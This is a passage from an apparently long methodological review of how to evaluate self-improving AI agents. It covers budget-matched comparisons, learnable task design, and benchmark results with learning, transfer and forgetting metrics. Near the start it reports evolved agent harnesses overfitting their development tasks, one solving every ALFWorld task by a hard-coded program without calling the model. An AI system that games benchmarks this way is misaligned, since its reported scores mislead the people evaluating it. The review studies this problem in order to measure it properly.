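The benchmarks may differ as well. Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Delta Attribution*, split the gains from harness evolution into three parts:

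extra computation = original harness at the evolved harness's budget − original harness

overfitting = evolved harness − evolved harness with its shortcuts disabled

remainder = evolved harness with its shortcuts disabled − original harness at the evolved harness's budget

Overfitting, extra computation and the remainder add up to the total gain. In 21 settings with a significant gain on the tasks used for evolution, overfitting accounted for 54% of the gain on average and extra computation for 14%. In ALFWorld, the source of AgentBench's household tasks, one harness grew into a 503-line program that solved every development task without calling the language model. On SWE-bench Verified, by contrast, the remainder made up more than half of the gain in all five settings where the gain was significant.

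The remainder is an upper limit on real improvement, because some overfitting may escape detection. In two of those five SWE-bench settings, the remainder was 100% of the development gain, but the evolved harness did worse than the original on held-out tasks, so an equal budget can't replace held-out testing. *Raven* (2026) reports held-out improvements on all seven benchmarks tried with Qwen3.6-27B, including Terminal-Bench 2, although the SWE-bench result did not meet the paper's criterion for a reliable gain. Those results compare the evolved harness with the initial one, so extra computation per attempt may explain part of the improvement.

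### Matching tokens, attempts and feedback

Tokens are usually the best unit for comparing the budgets of two agents that use the same model, provided that the evaluator counts every call. A memory system uses tokens to write, retrieve and check lessons, as well as to do the task. *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* (Hajimiri, Aminbeidokhti and colleagues, 2026) counted all of these for three methods that learn while they work through WebArena. One saves workflows, another saves skills as Python code, and the third, ReasoningBank, saves lessons. The control had no memory but could take 15 steps per task instead of 10.

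| Model | Control | Workflows | Skills | Lessons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 44.8% (74) | 39.3% (99) | 41.0% (107) | 39.3% (83) |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 32.7% (90) | 27.0% (89) | 29.0% (100) | 24.6% (81) |
| Qwen 3.6-27B | 42.1% (96) | 38.0% (115) | 40.2% (126) | 37.0% (102) |

The numbers in parentheses are thousands of tokens per task. The control had the highest success rate with all three models and usually used fewer tokens. It also had a simple program that removed duplicated text from web pages, so the extra steps may not account for its whole lead. A stricter control would give the same program to every agent.

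Hajimiri and colleagues used a step limit because matching budgets exactly is impractical when agents decide for themselves how long to work. An evaluator can use a pilot to set the limit so that average token use is about equal, then report actual use. But extra steps help only an agent that would otherwise run out. When Song and colleagues raised their usual limit of 30 steps to 50, GPT-5.6 Sol gained only 0.9 points. Few of Hippo's runs had reached even 30 steps. When an agent rarely reaches its limit, additional attempts are a better use of the budget.

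Counting attempts is simpler but can hide large differences in compute. *Where Autonomy Belongs* (2026) gives several program-evolution systems 50 proposals each, with up to two repairs for each proposal that fails to run, so a run can take 50 to 150 model calls. For agents that don't work in discrete proposals, it matches running time instead. Money is a useful unit when the systems use different models. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) gave each method $20 per problem. Plain random sampling matched or beat the evolutionary system ShinkaEvolve on four of nine problems, and sampling that built on earlier answers did so on six.

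Feedback can matter more than any of these. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, five independent attempts added 4.1 points when the model chose its own answer and 14.4 when test results determined the choice, because the tests identified successes that the model missed. If a learning agent sees the test result for a task and then tries that task again, the frozen agent needs the same information to choose among its attempts. Feedback from separate learning tasks doesn't need to be matched, because the experiment measures the ability to carry it over, which the frozen agent lacks.

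### The cost of learning

The learning phase can use far more compute than the test. *Capability-Driven Self-Evolution of Agent Memory* (2026) compares three systems that revised an agent's memory over 20 rounds, and each used roughly 70 to 200 million tokens. The full compute used for learning includes failed attempts, rejected changes and the evaluations used to reject them. Wang and colleagues left the compute for editing the harness out of their Terminal-Bench budget. This omission favored the methods that lost, so it was harmless, but it would have weakened the result if those methods had won.

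*Predict Before You Modify* (2026) has a practical way to set a common budget that covers changing and testing the agent. The researchers run the baseline system to completion five times, add up the tokens each run uses for those two steps, and give every method the median total. *BOXBOX* (2026) instead gives each run four hours for the task, evaluation and changes to the harness, and also reports the cost in dollars.

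An agent that learns once and then works on many tasks can spread the cost over them:

cost per task = cost of one task after learning + cost of learning / number of later tasks

Suppose learning takes 100 million tokens and each later task takes either agent 2 million. Over 50 tasks, learning adds 2 million tokens per task, so an equal budget gives the frozen agent two attempts at each task. Over 5,000 tasks, learning adds only 20,000 tokens per task, or 1% of an attempt, so it is fair to give both agents one attempt per task. If the trained agent instead needs 1.5 million tokens per task and succeeds as often as the frozen agent, it saves 500,000 tokens per task and makes up for the tokens used in learning after 200 tasks.

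The number of later tasks should reflect the agent's intended use, not be chosen to make the agent look economical. Hajimiri and colleagues point out that spreading the cost over later tasks works badly when an agent rarely returns to an environment or the environment changes. If the agent keeps learning on every task, the cost also keeps growing. Hu and colleagues say that the EvoMAS pool settles after 300 to 400 tasks, and that the system can then select a stored design and run it once. On SWE-bench Verified, the evolution phase would therefore take up most of the 500 tasks.

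### When the agent will get only one attempt

Many agents can't retry in real use. An agent that sends the wrong email or pays the wrong invoice can't undo it by trying again, and a customer won't look through several answers to find the right one. From this point of view, at-least-once success is an unfair standard, because it gives the frozen agent credit for correct answers that nobody would have known to pick. Suppose a frozen agent succeeds in 60% of attempts and solves 75% of tasks at least once in five, while a learning agent succeeds in 72% of single attempts. If users get only one attempt, it would be a mistake to reject the learning agent for falling short of 75%.

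There is still a good case for the retry control. Many tasks allow private attempts before the agent commits to an answer. For example, a coding agent can write five patches in separate copies of a project and submit one. If it reaches 72% this way without learning, a company may have no reason to maintain a memory that could become outdated or contain wrong lessons. The control also exposes a common error in experiments where the agent learns on the test tasks themselves. The agent's later attempts at a task are retries even if it has taken notes, so only a comparison with a frozen agent given the same number of attempts can show whether the notes helped.

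Whether retries are fair therefore depends on how the frozen agent chooses its answer. If an agent will get only one chance in real use, the frozen agent may prepare several answers where the environment allows it, but it must choose one to submit using only information that would be available in real use, which excludes hidden tests and reference answers. If the learning agent can also prepare several answers, its attempts count toward the same budget.

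To show that experience made the agent better, an evaluator should give the learning agent and the frozen agent one attempt each at every held-out task, with similar token limits. To show that learning was worth its cost, the evaluator should also add the learning agent's share of that cost to the frozen agent's budget and let the frozen agent use the extra tokens for more steps or more private attempts. If an agent passes only the first test, it has learned something, but the money would have been better spent on retries.

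## Choosing tasks that can only be mastered through experience

If an agent can't learn anything useful from the tasks, it will score no better than an otherwise identical frozen agent. Ordinary benchmarks tend to have this problem because their developers choose varied, unrelated tasks and reset the environment between them. In AgentBench's database environment, an agent that has worked out the columns of a table of Olympic medals can't use that knowledge to answer a question about a different table. It can still learn the answer format and some general habits, but a strong model already has most of those.

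A gain of zero on a fixed benchmark suite could mean that the agent can't learn or that there was nothing to learn. To tell these apart, an evaluator needs tasks on which experience could improve performance.

### What makes a set of tasks learnable

Asawa and colleagues admit a task to Continual Learning Bench only if it meets three conditions. First, the frozen agent must start well below the maximum score, and the knowledge it lacks must be specific to the task, because otherwise a stronger model could close the gap without learning anything. Second, the problems must share some hidden structure, such as a database's undocumented conventions. Third, earlier problems must reveal that structure through test failures, error messages or other observations.

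The last condition is easy to overlook. Suppose a database stores prices in cents, and an agent reads 1999 as $1,999. If the agent never learns that this answer is wrong, it may save the wrong rule and repeat the mistake on every later question about prices.

A radio-monitoring task in the benchmark meets the first two conditions especially clearly. The agent receives 90 scans of a radio band and has to report which channels are in use, including those whose transmitters are currently silent. A frozen agent is given only the current scan. All 12 systems tested scored about 19.8 out of 90 when frozen, whichever model they used, while GPT-5.4 scored 46.2 when given its past scans.

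In the benchmark's poker task, the frozen systems won from 37 to 317 big blinds (the standard unit of stakes), and no system gained more than 59 from experience. Poker scores therefore differ mostly because of how well the models already played. Games with invented rules reduce this problem, because a model can't have studied them in advance.

### Continual Learning Bench: six domains with hidden structure

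Continual Learning Bench, from June 2026, has one task in each of six domains, and each task is a sequence of related problems. The last two columns of the table show the share of its headroom that Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained from experience, one when it had its full conversation history and the other when it had a notepad. These shares are calculated from the published totals.

| Domain | What experience can reveal | Problems | Full history | Notepad |
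|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radio monitoring | Which channels exist, including silent ones | 90 scans | 24% | 23% |
| Software repair | Where the code lives and how to test it | 19 issues | 23% | 8% |
| Disease studies | How patients' traits affect survival | 20 reports | 7% | 16% |
| Database questions | Table layouts and data formats | 40 questions | 25% | 11% |
| Poker | Opponents' fixed habits | 120 hands | 3% | −25% |
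| Sales forecasting | Stable growth rates and price effects | 12 forecasts | 71% | 75% |

Asawa and colleagues use the database task as their running example. The agent answers 40 questions about Amazon product reviews without being told how the database is organized. Column names are obscure abbreviations, and prices are in cents for electronics but dollars for other products. The agent may run up to 15 exploratory queries per question. A correct answer after q queries scores 1 − q/15, and a wrong answer scores zero. An agent that remembers the right table and needs one query scores 0.93, while one that needs four queries to find it again scores 0.73.

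After question 20, the database changes. A new column holds the updated electronics prices, but the old column remains. One table gets the suffix "legacy" and loses some of its rows, and another table replaces it. An agent that relies on its old notes may query outdated prices without getting an error message. The task therefore also tests whether the agent can stop relying on knowledge that used to be correct.

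Two of the researchers reviewed each task, and then two or three experts in the field checked it, spending an average of 2.1 hours per round. They judged whether the work was realistic, whether knowledge from early problems would help with later ones, and whether the improvement would be large enough to measure. Expert approval doesn't guarantee that current agents can learn a task. In the disease studies, the experts considered the hidden structure learnable, but Asawa and colleagues found that no system learned it.

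The researchers ran almost every system five times on each task, usually changing the order of the problems within each stage. The full-history agent had the highest average gain, 25.4% of its headroom, followed by Claude Code with the same model at 23.9%. The notepad version reached 18.2%. ACE, which keeps a playbook of lessons, gained only 8.6% with GPT-5.4. It was also the most expensive system, costing $62.80 for a full run, compared with $30.40 for the full-history agent.

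Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the whole history works better than dedicated memory systems, and their results support this for most of the systems they tested. With GPT-5.4, however, a memory system called Mem0 gained 20.2% and full history 20.1%. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the notepad did slightly better than full history. The sequences are short enough for the history to remain useful, so the ranking may change over months of work.

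The averages also depend heavily on single domains. Sales forecasting accounts for nearly half of the leader's average gain. Most of the notepad agent's shortfall came from poker, where it won 317 big blinds when frozen and only 115 with its notes. Without poker, the averages would be about 30% for full history and 27% for the notepad.

Agents often put too much weight on their latest feedback. In one sales run, an agent decided it had overestimated demand for a bed frame, so it predicted almost no growth for five years. Its score dropped slightly, from 0.945 to 0.936, and it then predicted growth of about 16% a year for the same product. An agent that weighed all the past sales data would have had little reason to change its forecast so much.

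### When the gain comes from a failing frozen agent

A learning agent's gain over a frozen agent can be large because the frozen agent fails, rather than because the learning agent keeps improving. Asawa and colleagues warn about this in the database task, where the frozen agent's score often drops to zero while the learning agent's stays above a floor. Avoiding those failures can still be a real benefit of experience, because an agent that knows the tables is less likely to run out of queries. But the gain would look the same if the frozen agent failed for a reason unrelated to what the learning agent had learned.

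In the disease studies, the Sonnet notepad agent had the largest gain of the 12 systems but also the lowest score. With its notes, it scored −0.78, worse than predicting the same average survival rate for every group of patients. Its gain was positive only because it scored even lower, −1.58, when frozen. The full-history agent, which uses the same model, scored 0.58 when frozen, so the notepad harness may have made the frozen agent worse, or the low frozen score may have been due to chance.

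Luck is hard to rule out because the researchers ran each frozen system only once per task. In the per-task results, the gain has the same reported error as the learning agent's score, as if the frozen score were exact. An evaluator should run the frozen agent as many times as the learning agent, and compare its score with that of a plain frozen agent using the same model.

### Continual Learning Exam: ladders without a reset

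*Continual Learning Exam*, from October 2026, uses longer tasks in which later levels draw on the results of earlier ones. More than 50 professionals wrote the 120 tasks, each with five levels. In one task, the agent works for a team that uses an old version of a processor design. It first identifies which later bug fixes affect the team's chips, then diagnoses a faulty counter, adapts the fixes, reviews security, and finally documents the faults for customers.

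An agent has to pass each level to unlock the next, and unreached levels count as failures. To pass a level, it must satisfy every item on a checklist, which has 27 items on average. A language-model agent grades the items, and on a sample of 732 it agreed with human graders 96.9% of the time. Agreement on whole levels could be lower, because one wrongly failed item fails the whole level.

The researchers tested every combination of harness and model under two conditions. In one, the agent could submit its work once per level. In the other, an agent that failed learned which checklist category had caused the failure and could revise its work once. The best system, Claude Code with Claude Opus 5, passed 42.2% of the 600 levels with one submission and 47.7% when allowed a revision. Even with the revision, it completed only 28 of the 120 ladders.

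Claude Sonnet 5 rose by 13.2 points, from 27.0% to 40.2%, far more than the median gain of 5.3 points. One combination fell from 11.3% to 10.0% despite the extra chance. Each condition was run only once, so the drop could be random variation, or the agent may have saved unhelpful lessons from the feedback.

Neither condition resets the agent's state, so there is no frozen agent for comparison. The scores show how much professional work an agent with a memory can complete, but not whether experience from earlier levels or ladders helped. *Continual Learning Exam* acknowledges this and describes the missing experiment, which would reset the agent to its initial knowledge before each ladder and keep everything else the same.

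With revision allowed, agents that had passed level 1 of a ladder also passed level 2 on a median of 55% of ladders. For agents that had passed level 4, the median share that also passed level 5 was 80%, but the median number of ladders behind these percentages fell from 75 to 14. A frozen agent could show the same rise without learning, because the ladders it found hard would already have dropped out.

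The design makes it possible to add the missing control. An evaluator can start a run at any level and supply the files that the earlier levels would have produced. There are two useful resets:

- **Before each ladder:** clearing the agent's memory measures the value of what it carries from one ladder to another.
- **Before each level:** clearing the memory but leaving the earlier files in place measures the value of what it remembers within a ladder.

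The files have to stay because 88 of the 120 ladders refer to files from earlier levels. Without them, a frozen agent might fail, and the evaluator would mistake the effect of the missing files for a benefit of memory. Starting both agents at the same level would also solve the problem of hard ladders dropping out.

### Training tasks paired with held-out tasks

In a sequence of problems, each problem is both a chance to learn and a test. Another design separates the two. The agent first learns from a set of training tasks, and the evaluator then tests it on different tasks that require the same knowledge.

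*GDPevo* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contains 24 groups of business tasks, each with five training tasks and five held-out tasks in the same simulated company. Every company has its own rules, which a model can't know from its training data. In one group, the agent handles sales leads and must discover which contacts get priority and which are on a blacklist. Each training task reveals some of the rules, and the held-out tasks combine them in new ways, so an agent that only memorized the training answers would do poorly.

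The researchers tested each agent without training and with three kinds of help during training. After training, the agent wrote what it had learned into a skill file, which a new copy of the agent used on the held-out tasks. The scores are percentages averaged over three runs.

| Agent | No training | Training questions only | Scores for its own attempts | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
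| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 49.4 | 55.8 | 57.8 | 64.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code | 50.6 | 55.1 | 59.3 | 67.1 |
| GLM-5.2 in Claude Code | 46.1 | 51.0 | 55.5 | 60.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview in Claude Code | 43.6 | 46.2 | 47.2 | 48.8 |

Gains ranged from 2.6 to 16.4 points. Even agents that saw only the questions improved, probably in part because they learned how to use the company's systems. Some of the improvement in the other columns may have the same source, so those gains may not come entirely from learning the hidden rules.

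Zhou and colleagues also estimated how well an informed agent could do. They gave non-specialists working with GPT-5.5 the training tasks, along with the answers, notes and grading rules for those tasks. These pairs scored 91.6% on the held-out tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 closed about 40% of the gap between its untrained score and this ceiling, while DeepSeek closed about 11%. The ceiling is only approximate for agents that work alone or use other models.

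The researchers selected tasks that agents could learn, so the gains don't show how much agents would learn in an average company. They kept a group of tasks only if a calibration agent scored roughly 40% to 60% without training, improved by about 10 to 30 points with the correct answers, and stayed below 80%. The calibration agent was GPT-5.5 in Codex, so its 15-point gain in the table is partly a result of how the researchers chose the tasks. This selection is reasonable for comparing learning methods, as long as nobody presents the gain as a forecast.

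Training sometimes made agents worse. In a group of tasks about court records, DeepSeek's score fell from 48.4% to 39.8% after it trained with correct answers. It had learned rules without their conditions, so it treated fees that happened to be absent from several training cases as fees it should never charge. It scored 73.9% when it repeated the training tasks with its new skill, so an evaluator who tested only on those tasks would have reported successful learning.

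In a group of clinical triage tasks, the agent could read most of the decisive medical rules during the test, so training had little to add. GLM-5.2's score fell from 64.3% to 58.9% after it saw the correct answers. In one training case, a patient with low potassium and no heart symptoms needed a follow-up at 08:00. The learned time was wrong for a held-out case with dangerous symptoms, because the visible rules called for urgent treatment.

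### Finding learnable tasks in existing suites

*EvoAgentBench* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) includes a task only if it shares a reusable procedure with at least one other task. To find these procedures, the researchers collected three models' attempts at 2,605 tasks from four fixed suites. A language model extracted procedures from the attempts, such as a way to search for evidence or avoid a common programming mistake. Other models and human experts then decided which procedures were the same.

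| Source suite | Domain | Original tasks | Tasks kept | Training / held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp-Plus | Web research | 830 | 572 (69%) | 154 / 65 |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming problems | 1,055 | 268 (25%) | 182 / 86 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Software repair | 500 | 113 (23%) | 87 / 56 |
| GDPval | Office work | 220 | 155 (70%) | 105 / 60 |

In total, they kept 1,108 tasks, or 43%. From these they chose 528 training tasks and 267 held-out tasks, making sure that every held-out task shared a procedure with at least one training task. The figures probably understate how much there is to learn, because only reusable operations counted as procedures. Knowing where a project keeps its code didn't count, although that kind of knowledge helps with the software task in Continual Learning Bench.

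Gao and colleagues then checked that the training tasks contained something useful. They turned the shared procedures into skills and gave the agent the ones that matched each held-out task. These curated skills raised the average score by 5.8 to 10.5 points, depending on the model, and helped in all 24 combinations of model, harness and domain. Some of the individual gains are too small to distinguish from chance, but gains in every combination are good evidence that the tasks are learnable.

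Agents that had to find and apply the lessons themselves did less well. The researchers tested Memento, which retrieves a similar past case; ReasoningBank, which retrieves written lessons; and GEPA, which rewrites a single prompt. Their average effects ranged from −2.4 to +5.7 points, and each method lowered the score in at least 4 of the 24 combinations. The largest drop was in software repair, where Memento lowered the score from 45.8% to 9.5%.

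The curated skills worked in the same combinations, so there was something to learn. But the comparison is not entirely fair to the automatic methods, because the researchers used hidden labels to choose the right skills for each held-out task, and an agent in real use would not have those labels. The curated result therefore shows what experience could contribute if an agent extracted the lessons well and always retrieved the right ones.

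### The argument over chaining existing suites

The simplest way to build a learning test is to put existing tasks in a sequence and let the agent keep its memory. *StreamBench* (2024) did this with datasets for SQL queries, programming, tool use and medical diagnosis. It shuffled each dataset once and, after each answer, told the agent only whether that answer was correct. *StreamBench* acknowledges that most public datasets have no time-related dependency between their tasks.

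In *LifelongAgentBench*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) tried to create such connections by building interdependent tasks around specific skills in database, operating system and knowledge graph environments, the same domains as AgentBench's code group. Simply replaying past experience helped only a little, partly because much of it was irrelevant and took up the model's limited context. *Learning What to Remember* (2026) also tests agents in these three environments and adds sequential versions of ALFWorld and a programming suite, while *AgentStream* (2026) chains whole benchmarks together.

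Asawa and colleagues argue that chaining tasks from standard suites can't properly test learning, because the tasks are diverse and independent, and a capable model could do well on all of them without learning. They similarly criticize LifelongAgentBench for including skills a model may already have, such as basic SQL and command-line operations. Zhou and colleagues add that a gain can't be attributed to what the agent learned in training unless someone has matched the training tasks to the test tasks.

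This last objection goes too far when there is a proper control. If a learning agent beats a frozen agent with the same model, harness and budget by more than chance would explain, its experience made the difference, even if the tasks came from a chained suite. The evaluator still needs altered tasks and traces to find out what the agent learned.

The objections are strongest when the gain is zero, because the agent may have had nothing to learn. A chained suite can therefore support a claim that an agent learns, but not that it can't learn.

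Chaining existing suites also has advantages. The suites offer many difficult tasks with established graders, a breadth that Zhou and colleagues acknowledge. Chained suites may also be closer to the mixture of related and unrelated work that many agents face. A company that wants to know whether memory will help with its ordinary workload would learn little from a test in which every task depends on a hidden rule.

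The two sides differ less in practice than in principle. Continual Learning Bench takes its software task from an existing suite, SWE-bench. Asawa and colleagues selected 19 issues from two projects, with each project's issues spanning at most a year, and scored the agent on how few steps it needed. EvoAgentBench similarly reuses four suites. Old tasks can therefore test learning well if someone selects them for what they share, whereas tasks in a random sequence are related only by chance.

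An evaluator can check a candidate task set before running a full experiment by testing an informed agent, which is a frozen agent given a short written summary of what the training tasks should teach, without any answers to the test tasks. Suppose the frozen agent scores 45% without the summary and 47% with it. Either the training tasks teach little that helps on the test tasks, in which case a learning agent that gains nothing has missed little, or the summary omits what matters. If the informed agent instead scores 70% and a learning agent scores 47%, the knowledge was useful and the learning agent failed to acquire or apply most of it.

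## Computing learning curves, transfer and forgetting

An agent that works through learnable tasks produces a series of scores, and plotting them in order gives a learning curve. Suppose an agent plays the same game five times, keeps its memory between episodes, and scores 20, 30, 50, 45 and 55 out of 100. Four numbers are common summaries of such a curve:

| Measure | Calculation | Value | What it misses |
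|---|---|---|---|
| Best score | Highest of the five | 55 | Whether the agent can repeat it |
| Mean score | 200 / 5 | 40 | Whether scores rose or fell |
| Learning gain | Average of the last two − average of the first two | 50 − 25 = 25 | The middle of the curve |
| Slope | Steepness of the best-fitting straight line | 8.5 points per episode | Bends in the curve |

With t for the episode number, y for the score and bars for averages, the slope is:

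slope = Σ(t − t̄)(yₜ − ȳ) / Σ(t − t̄)² = (40 + 10 + 0 + 5 + 30) / 10 = 8.5

Only the learning gain and the slope show the direction of change. If the same scores came in reverse order, the learning gain would be −25 and the slope −8.5, but the best score would still be 55 and the mean 40.

Learning gain and slope can also penalize quick learners. Suppose an agent scores 20 in its first episode and 55 in every later one, so all of its improvement comes after a single attempt. Its slope is only 7, and its learning gain is only 17.5 because the second episode counts as "early" even though the agent has already improved by then. Of the four numbers, only its mean of 48 favors it.

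A best score also tends to rise with the number of attempts, whether or not the agent learns. *Actions Should EARN Their Credit* (2026) adds a useful check, the share of final episodes that match the agent's peak. In the example, one of the last two episodes matches that peak.

Learning gain compares an agent's scores with its own earlier ones, so unlike the gain over a frozen agent, it can't rule out causes other than learning when scores rise.

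### Learn2Play Bench: four measures on unfamiliar games

*Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu et al., 2026) applied these four measures to 20 new text games whose rules agents have to discover by playing. In one game, stealing a colleague's lunch leads to promotion but hard work doesn't. Ten games repeat the same situation in every episode. The other ten change the characters, menus or layouts between episodes but keep the same rules.

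Agents play five episodes of most games and ten episodes of each of the five hardest, which count three times as much in the averages. In the ten-episode games, learning gain compares the first three episodes with the last three. Every agent plays each game in three independent trials. Each score is a percentage of a reference score, which is a proven maximum in 14 games and a partial or estimated maximum in six.

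They tested eleven models in the same harness, OpenCode:

| Player | Best | Mean | Learning gain | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 80.1 | 61.0 | 23.0 | 5.22 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 76.2 | 56.1 | 23.8 | 5.88 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 74.5 | 53.8 | 21.3 | 5.13 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 72.5 | 51.1 | 25.2 | 6.30 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 72.0 | 52.2 | 19.8 | 5.37 |
| Kimi K3 | 68.5 | 50.2 | 17.1 | 4.24 |
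| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 58.3 | 39.9 | 10.7 | 2.47 |
| GPT-5.6-SOL | 57.0 | 41.1 | 14.5 | 3.71 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 55.9 | 35.6 | 15.7 | 3.72 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 54.2 | 38.2 | 14.7 | 3.66 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 34.0 | 22.3 | 9.2 | 1.83 |
| Best human in each game | 84.3 | 53.5 | 21.6 | 7.33 |
| Average human | 43.6 | 31.2 | 10.4 | 2.72 |

Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest and Qwen 3.8 Max improved most, but Qwen's lead in learning gain is small enough to be due to chance. The ranking by improvement also depends on whether gains are adjusted for how much room each model had to improve. If scores in the middle episodes were about halfway between the early and late ones, Opus 5.5 started near 50 and Qwen near 38. Opus 5.5 would then have closed about 46% of its remaining distance to 100, and Qwen about 41%.

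The harness also matters. In Claude Code, the older Claude Opus 5 had a best score of 81.8 and a learning gain of 27.1, and beat all eleven OpenCode agents on all four measures.

Li and colleagues ran six methods with three models to compare ways of keeping experience. The table gives the mean score, followed by the learning gain.

| What the agent keeps between episodes | Kimi K3 | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5 Mini |
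|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 31.9 / 0.3 | 36.6 / −5.1 | 30.5 / −0.1 |
| Raw history | 48.0 / 16.9 | 48.2 / 11.4 | 37.3 / 5.9 |
| Written reflections (Reflexion) | 40.4 / 14.8 | 48.8 / 11.6 | 34.4 / 3.6 |
| Short lessons (ReasoningBank) | 40.1 / 8.3 | 45.3 / 12.3 | 32.5 / −0.4 |
| A rewritten prompt and helper program (EvoTest) | 48.0 / 1.8 | 51.3 / 9.4 | 31.8 / 7.4 |
| Workflows from successful episodes (AWM) | 37.0 / 4.8 | 37.8 / 0.7 | 28.9 / −2.9 |

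The agents that kept nothing are frozen agents, and their scores did not rise consistently. Their best scores were still 17 to 23 points above their means, so a best score can greatly overstate the performance of an agent that learns nothing.

Raw history had the highest mean, learning gain and slope when averaged over the three models. With Opus 5, however, Reflexion beat it on all four measures, though only by tiny margins in mean, learning gain and slope. Li and colleagues suggest that raw records help because an agent can return to the evidence when an earlier conclusion proves wrong. In a game about combining gems, one EvoTest agent saw one combination fail and then wrote an instruction for itself to avoid many others, including one that would have worked. Its scores stayed at 81 to 83 from the second episode on. Li and colleagues say this case doesn't prove that summarizing caused the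 difference in the averages.

Two results show why learning gain should be reported with a frozen agent's score. EvoTest with Kimi K3 had a learning gain of only 1.8, but its mean score was 16.1 points above the frozen agent's. It may have learned most of what it needed in the first episode, or its harness may have helped from the start. GPT-5 Mini in OpenCode had a learning gain of 9.2, but its mean score of 22.3 was below the 30.5 that the same model scored in a simpler harness with no memory.

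The human results also need careful interpretation. Between 21 and 30 college students played each game, and the top human row combines the highest-scoring player from each one, so no single person achieved those results. The average student's best score was below those of ten of the eleven models. When their score had just dropped, the top three players in each game went on to beat their previous best in the following episode in 33% of cases, while agents did so in 22%. The researchers take this as a sign that people explore more, but their agent figure includes runs with no memory.

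For the reshuffled games, Li and colleagues also ran a control in which one situation repeated for ten episodes. Claude Sonnet 5's slope was 4.90 in the control and 2.23 when the situation changed. Much of its improvement therefore seems to have depended on remembering particular situations. Opus 5's slope fell much less, from 4.10 to 3.51. In one episode of an office game, Opus 5 used a rule about what bosses keep on their desks to choose actions for new bosses, and it earned the maximum of 137 points. Sonnet 5 tested each new boss's preferences from scratch and earned 67.

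### Transfer and forgetting on a repeated test

An evaluator can measure how other work affects what an agent learned in one game, which a learning curve from that game alone can't show. To do this, the evaluator repeatedly gives the agent the same test task and lets it learn only from the tasks in between. *PATH-Bench* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses this design. It tests the agent before any experience, again after a short block of related practice, and then at intervals during a long series of other tasks.

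Suppose an agent scores 40 on the first test, 60 after practice, and then 65, 50, 45 and 60. The measures use the four later scores:

forward transfer = average of (later score − first score) = (25 + 10 + 5 + 20) / 4 = 15

later improvement = average of max(0, later score − score after practice) = (5 + 0 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 1.25

forgetting = average of max(0, score after practice − later score) = (0 + 10 + 15 + 0) / 4 = 6.25

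Later improvement minus forgetting gives a net change of −5. Practice had added 20 points, and 20 − 5 = 15, which is the forward transfer. This holds for any set of scores:

forward transfer = gain from practice + later improvement − forgetting

An evaluator who reports only forward transfer can therefore miss a large loss. Of the eight memory systems Yang and colleagues tested, HippoRAG-v2 and AutoSkill had similar forward transfer on programming tasks when most of the tasks in between were unhelpful (7.0 and 6.7 points). But HippoRAG-v2's forgetting was 16.2 points, compared with 7.9 for AutoSkill. By the identity above, HippoRAG-v2 gained about 17 points from practice and then lost a net 10, while AutoSkill gained about 7 and kept nearly all of it.

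When rises and falls are counted separately, random variation adds to both. An agent whose ability never changes might score 60 after practice and then 65, 55, 65 and 55. Its later improvement and its forgetting would both be 2.5, though its average change is zero. Yang and colleagues give no transfer or forgetting figures for their memory-free agent, so it is unclear how much of the forgetting they measured is random variation. The remedy is to subtract the frozen agent's losses, as EvoPathBench does.

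### Where the measures come from

These measures descend from continual learning, the study of how neural networks learn a series of tasks without losing earlier ones. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, proposed testing a network on every task each time it finishes learning one. The results fill a table in which Rᵢ,ⱼ is the score on task j after learning task i. With T tasks:

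backward transfer = average of (R_T,ᵢ − Rᵢ,ᵢ) over every task but the last

forward transfer = average of (Rᵢ₋₁,ᵢ − bᵢ) over every task but the first

Here bᵢ is the score of an untrained network on task i. For an agent built on a language model, the frozen agent's score is the natural substitute. Negative backward transfer means forgetting. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato trained a plain network on 20 tasks made from rotated handwritten digits. With one pass through each task's data, backward transfer was −0.08 and final accuracy was 53%. With five passes, they were −0.40 and 43%, so more training on each task made the network forget more of the earlier ones.

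Backward transfer compares a task's accuracy at only two points in time. Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues (2018), in *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning*, give the example of a task whose accuracy goes from 0.7 to 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5 as the network learns three more tasks. The loss by backward transfer is 0.2, the drop from 0.7 to 0.5. Chaudhry and colleagues instead measure forgetting from the past peak of 0.8, which gives 0.3. But when scores are noisy, the peak is more likely than other scores to be high by luck, so this measure tends to exaggerate forgetting.

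The choice of which earlier score to measure the loss from also matters for agents. *LifeMem* (2026) ran GPT-4o-mini with a memory system through nine suites in sequence, starting with ALFWorld's household tasks. The agent scored 48.5% on ALFWorld right after learning from it, 50.7% after the second suite and 44.8% after the last. These percentages match 65, 68 and 60 successes on 134 problems. The loss is 3.7 points from the first score and 6.0 from the second, a difference of three problems.

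"Forward transfer" has several meanings in this literature, so a published figure means little without its formula. *Restricted Orthogonal Gradient Projection for Continual Learning* (2023) gives two definitions. One is based on the score just before the network learns the new task, and the other on the score just after, which also includes whatever the network learned from the new task itself. *A Domain-Agnostic Approach for Characterization of Lifelong Learning Systems* (2023) uses a third, the head start at the beginning of a new block of learning.

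Filling the whole table for ten groups of tasks takes 100 rounds of testing, before any repeats. Returning to a single test task takes much less work, but it only shows what happened on that task.

### Steps, tokens and time

An agent can also improve by doing the same work with fewer tokens. In *SEA-Eval*, Jiang, Ma and colleagues (2026) argue that equal success rates can hide large differences in learning. They gave five agents the same simple computer tasks three times in a row, then two variants with different details, such as another file name or website. Four agents used Claude Opus 4.6, and Codex used GPT-5.5. The table shows average tokens per task, in thousands.

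| Agent | First run | Second | Third | Variant 1 | Variant 2 | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenericAgent | 199 | 79 | 64 | 96 | 140 | 95.0% |
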